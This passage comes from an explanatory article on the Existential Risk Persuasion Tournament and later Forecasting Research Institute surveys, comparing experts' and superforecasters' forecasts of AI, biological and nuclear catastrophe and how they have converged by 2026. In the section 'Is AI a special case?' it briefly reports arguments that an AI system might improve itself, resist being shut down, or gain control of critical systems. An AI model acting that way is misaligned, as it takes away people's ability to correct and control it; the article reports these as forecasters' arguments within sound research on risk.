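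Clancy's remaining reason is the experts' track record. He adds up futurists' and biosecurity specialists' forecasts of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The middle of their ranges implied 2.75 attacks and the bottom implied 1.23, and there was apparently one. That favours the less worried specialists only slightly, because if attacks happen independently and 2.75 are expected, there would still be one or none about a quarter of the time.

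People can also have good reasons to worry about several dangers at once. Tournament participants named biological and nuclear weapons among the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, so someone who expects powerful AI soon has grounds for raising all three forecasts. So does someone who thinks governments respond poorly to warnings. A correlation between forecasts also can't show whether the high or the low forecasts are biased, because superforecasters could be too calm about every risk.

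A bigger problem for this explanation is that the gaps vary in size. If experts simply worried more, their forecasts should exceed superforecasters' by a similar factor for every danger. In the survey after the tournament, the median probability that a natural pandemic would kill 10% of humanity by 2100 was 1.5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For an engineered pandemic, the medians were 4% and 0.85%. The experts' median was therefore 1.5 times the superforecasters' for natural pandemics, 2 times for nuclear weapons, 4.7 times for engineered pandemics and 5.6 times for AI. The groups nearly agree about natural pandemics, which have a long history, and disagree most about engineered pandemics and AI, which have hardly any.

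### Is AI a special case?

One would expect that ordering if the groups handle missing evidence differently. There have been no AI catastrophes, so forecasters who start from past frequencies have little to work with, while those who start from mechanisms have many possibilities to consider. According to Hadshar, the more worried teams argued that an AI system might improve itself, resist being shut down, or gain control of critical systems because handing them over was efficient. The less worried teams replied that killing people in remote places would be very hard, that humans would defend themselves, and that societies would see the risk of giving AI control. In 2022, there was no track record that could settle these arguments.

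Much of the disagreement was about how far AI would advance. Clancy reports that the median AI expert gave a 25% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.75%. Growth that fast would probably require transformative AI. If the two groups disagreed only about AI progress, they should agree about the danger once they assume that advanced AI arrives.

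After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, which they described as cheap AI systems able to replace human labour entirely, had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the ratio between them fell only from about 9 to 6. When participants were asked instead to assume a year of economic growth above 15%, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Disagreement about the pace of AI therefore explains part of the gap, and much of the rest comes from different views of what advanced AI would do.

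The Forecasting Research Institute looked for the rest of the explanation in an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes 22 participants, chosen because they held opposing views. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a median probability of 20% to an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) caused by AI before 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. The medians were 32% and 1% when they were asked whether more than 60% of people would die within five years, so part of the first gap came from disagreement about how hard it would be to destroy humanity completely.

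Again, neither side moved much. Participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides closer. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

The two groups agreed far more about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would have severe effects on humanity within a thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics therefore also saw a substantial long-term risk. The groups disagreed mostly about how soon the harm might come and whether societies would have time to adapt, which is difficult to explain by temperament alone. Because the researchers picked participants for their disagreement, the study can't show how common either view is.

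### What AI has done since 2022

Participants in the tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had known answers, and the institute checked the forecasts against them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Three of the questions concerned scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. A fourth asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

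| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU benchmark (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY benchmark (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each result favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. The absence of a nuclear catastrophe from 1945 to 2024 favours the superforecasters' nuclear forecast by only 1.17 to 1. The four AI results are not independent evidence, since unexpectedly fast progress would tend to produce all of them together. But they show that forecasts about AI's capabilities can be tested within three years.

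Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, and experts were further off. Experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

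Skill at forecasting AI progress also doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and how worried they were about long-term risk.

### Where the two groups stand in 2026

Since 2025, the institute has run a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The survey's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

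Experts and superforecasters now largely agree about AI's progress, which they did not before. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, experts expect it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. For software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

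Panel members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again nine months later. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

Experts and superforecasters have also converged on some of the harms. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports medians of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The institute's work on AI-enabled biological risk has also found that the two groups roughly agree. If superforecasters were simply calmer than experts, they should have given lower figures on these questions too.

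The panel used the tournament's threshold for catastrophe, the death of at least 10% of humanity, but asked for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress. The median expert gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary does not report a superforecaster median for these scenarios, so the results can't be compared directly with the 2022 gap between experts and superforecasters.

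The experts' forecasts depend a lot on who is on the panel. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe, without assuming rapid progress. The newer, broader panel gave a lower chance even when told to assume that AI would match the best humans by 2030, and even though AI had advanced faster than either group expected in the four years between the forecasts.
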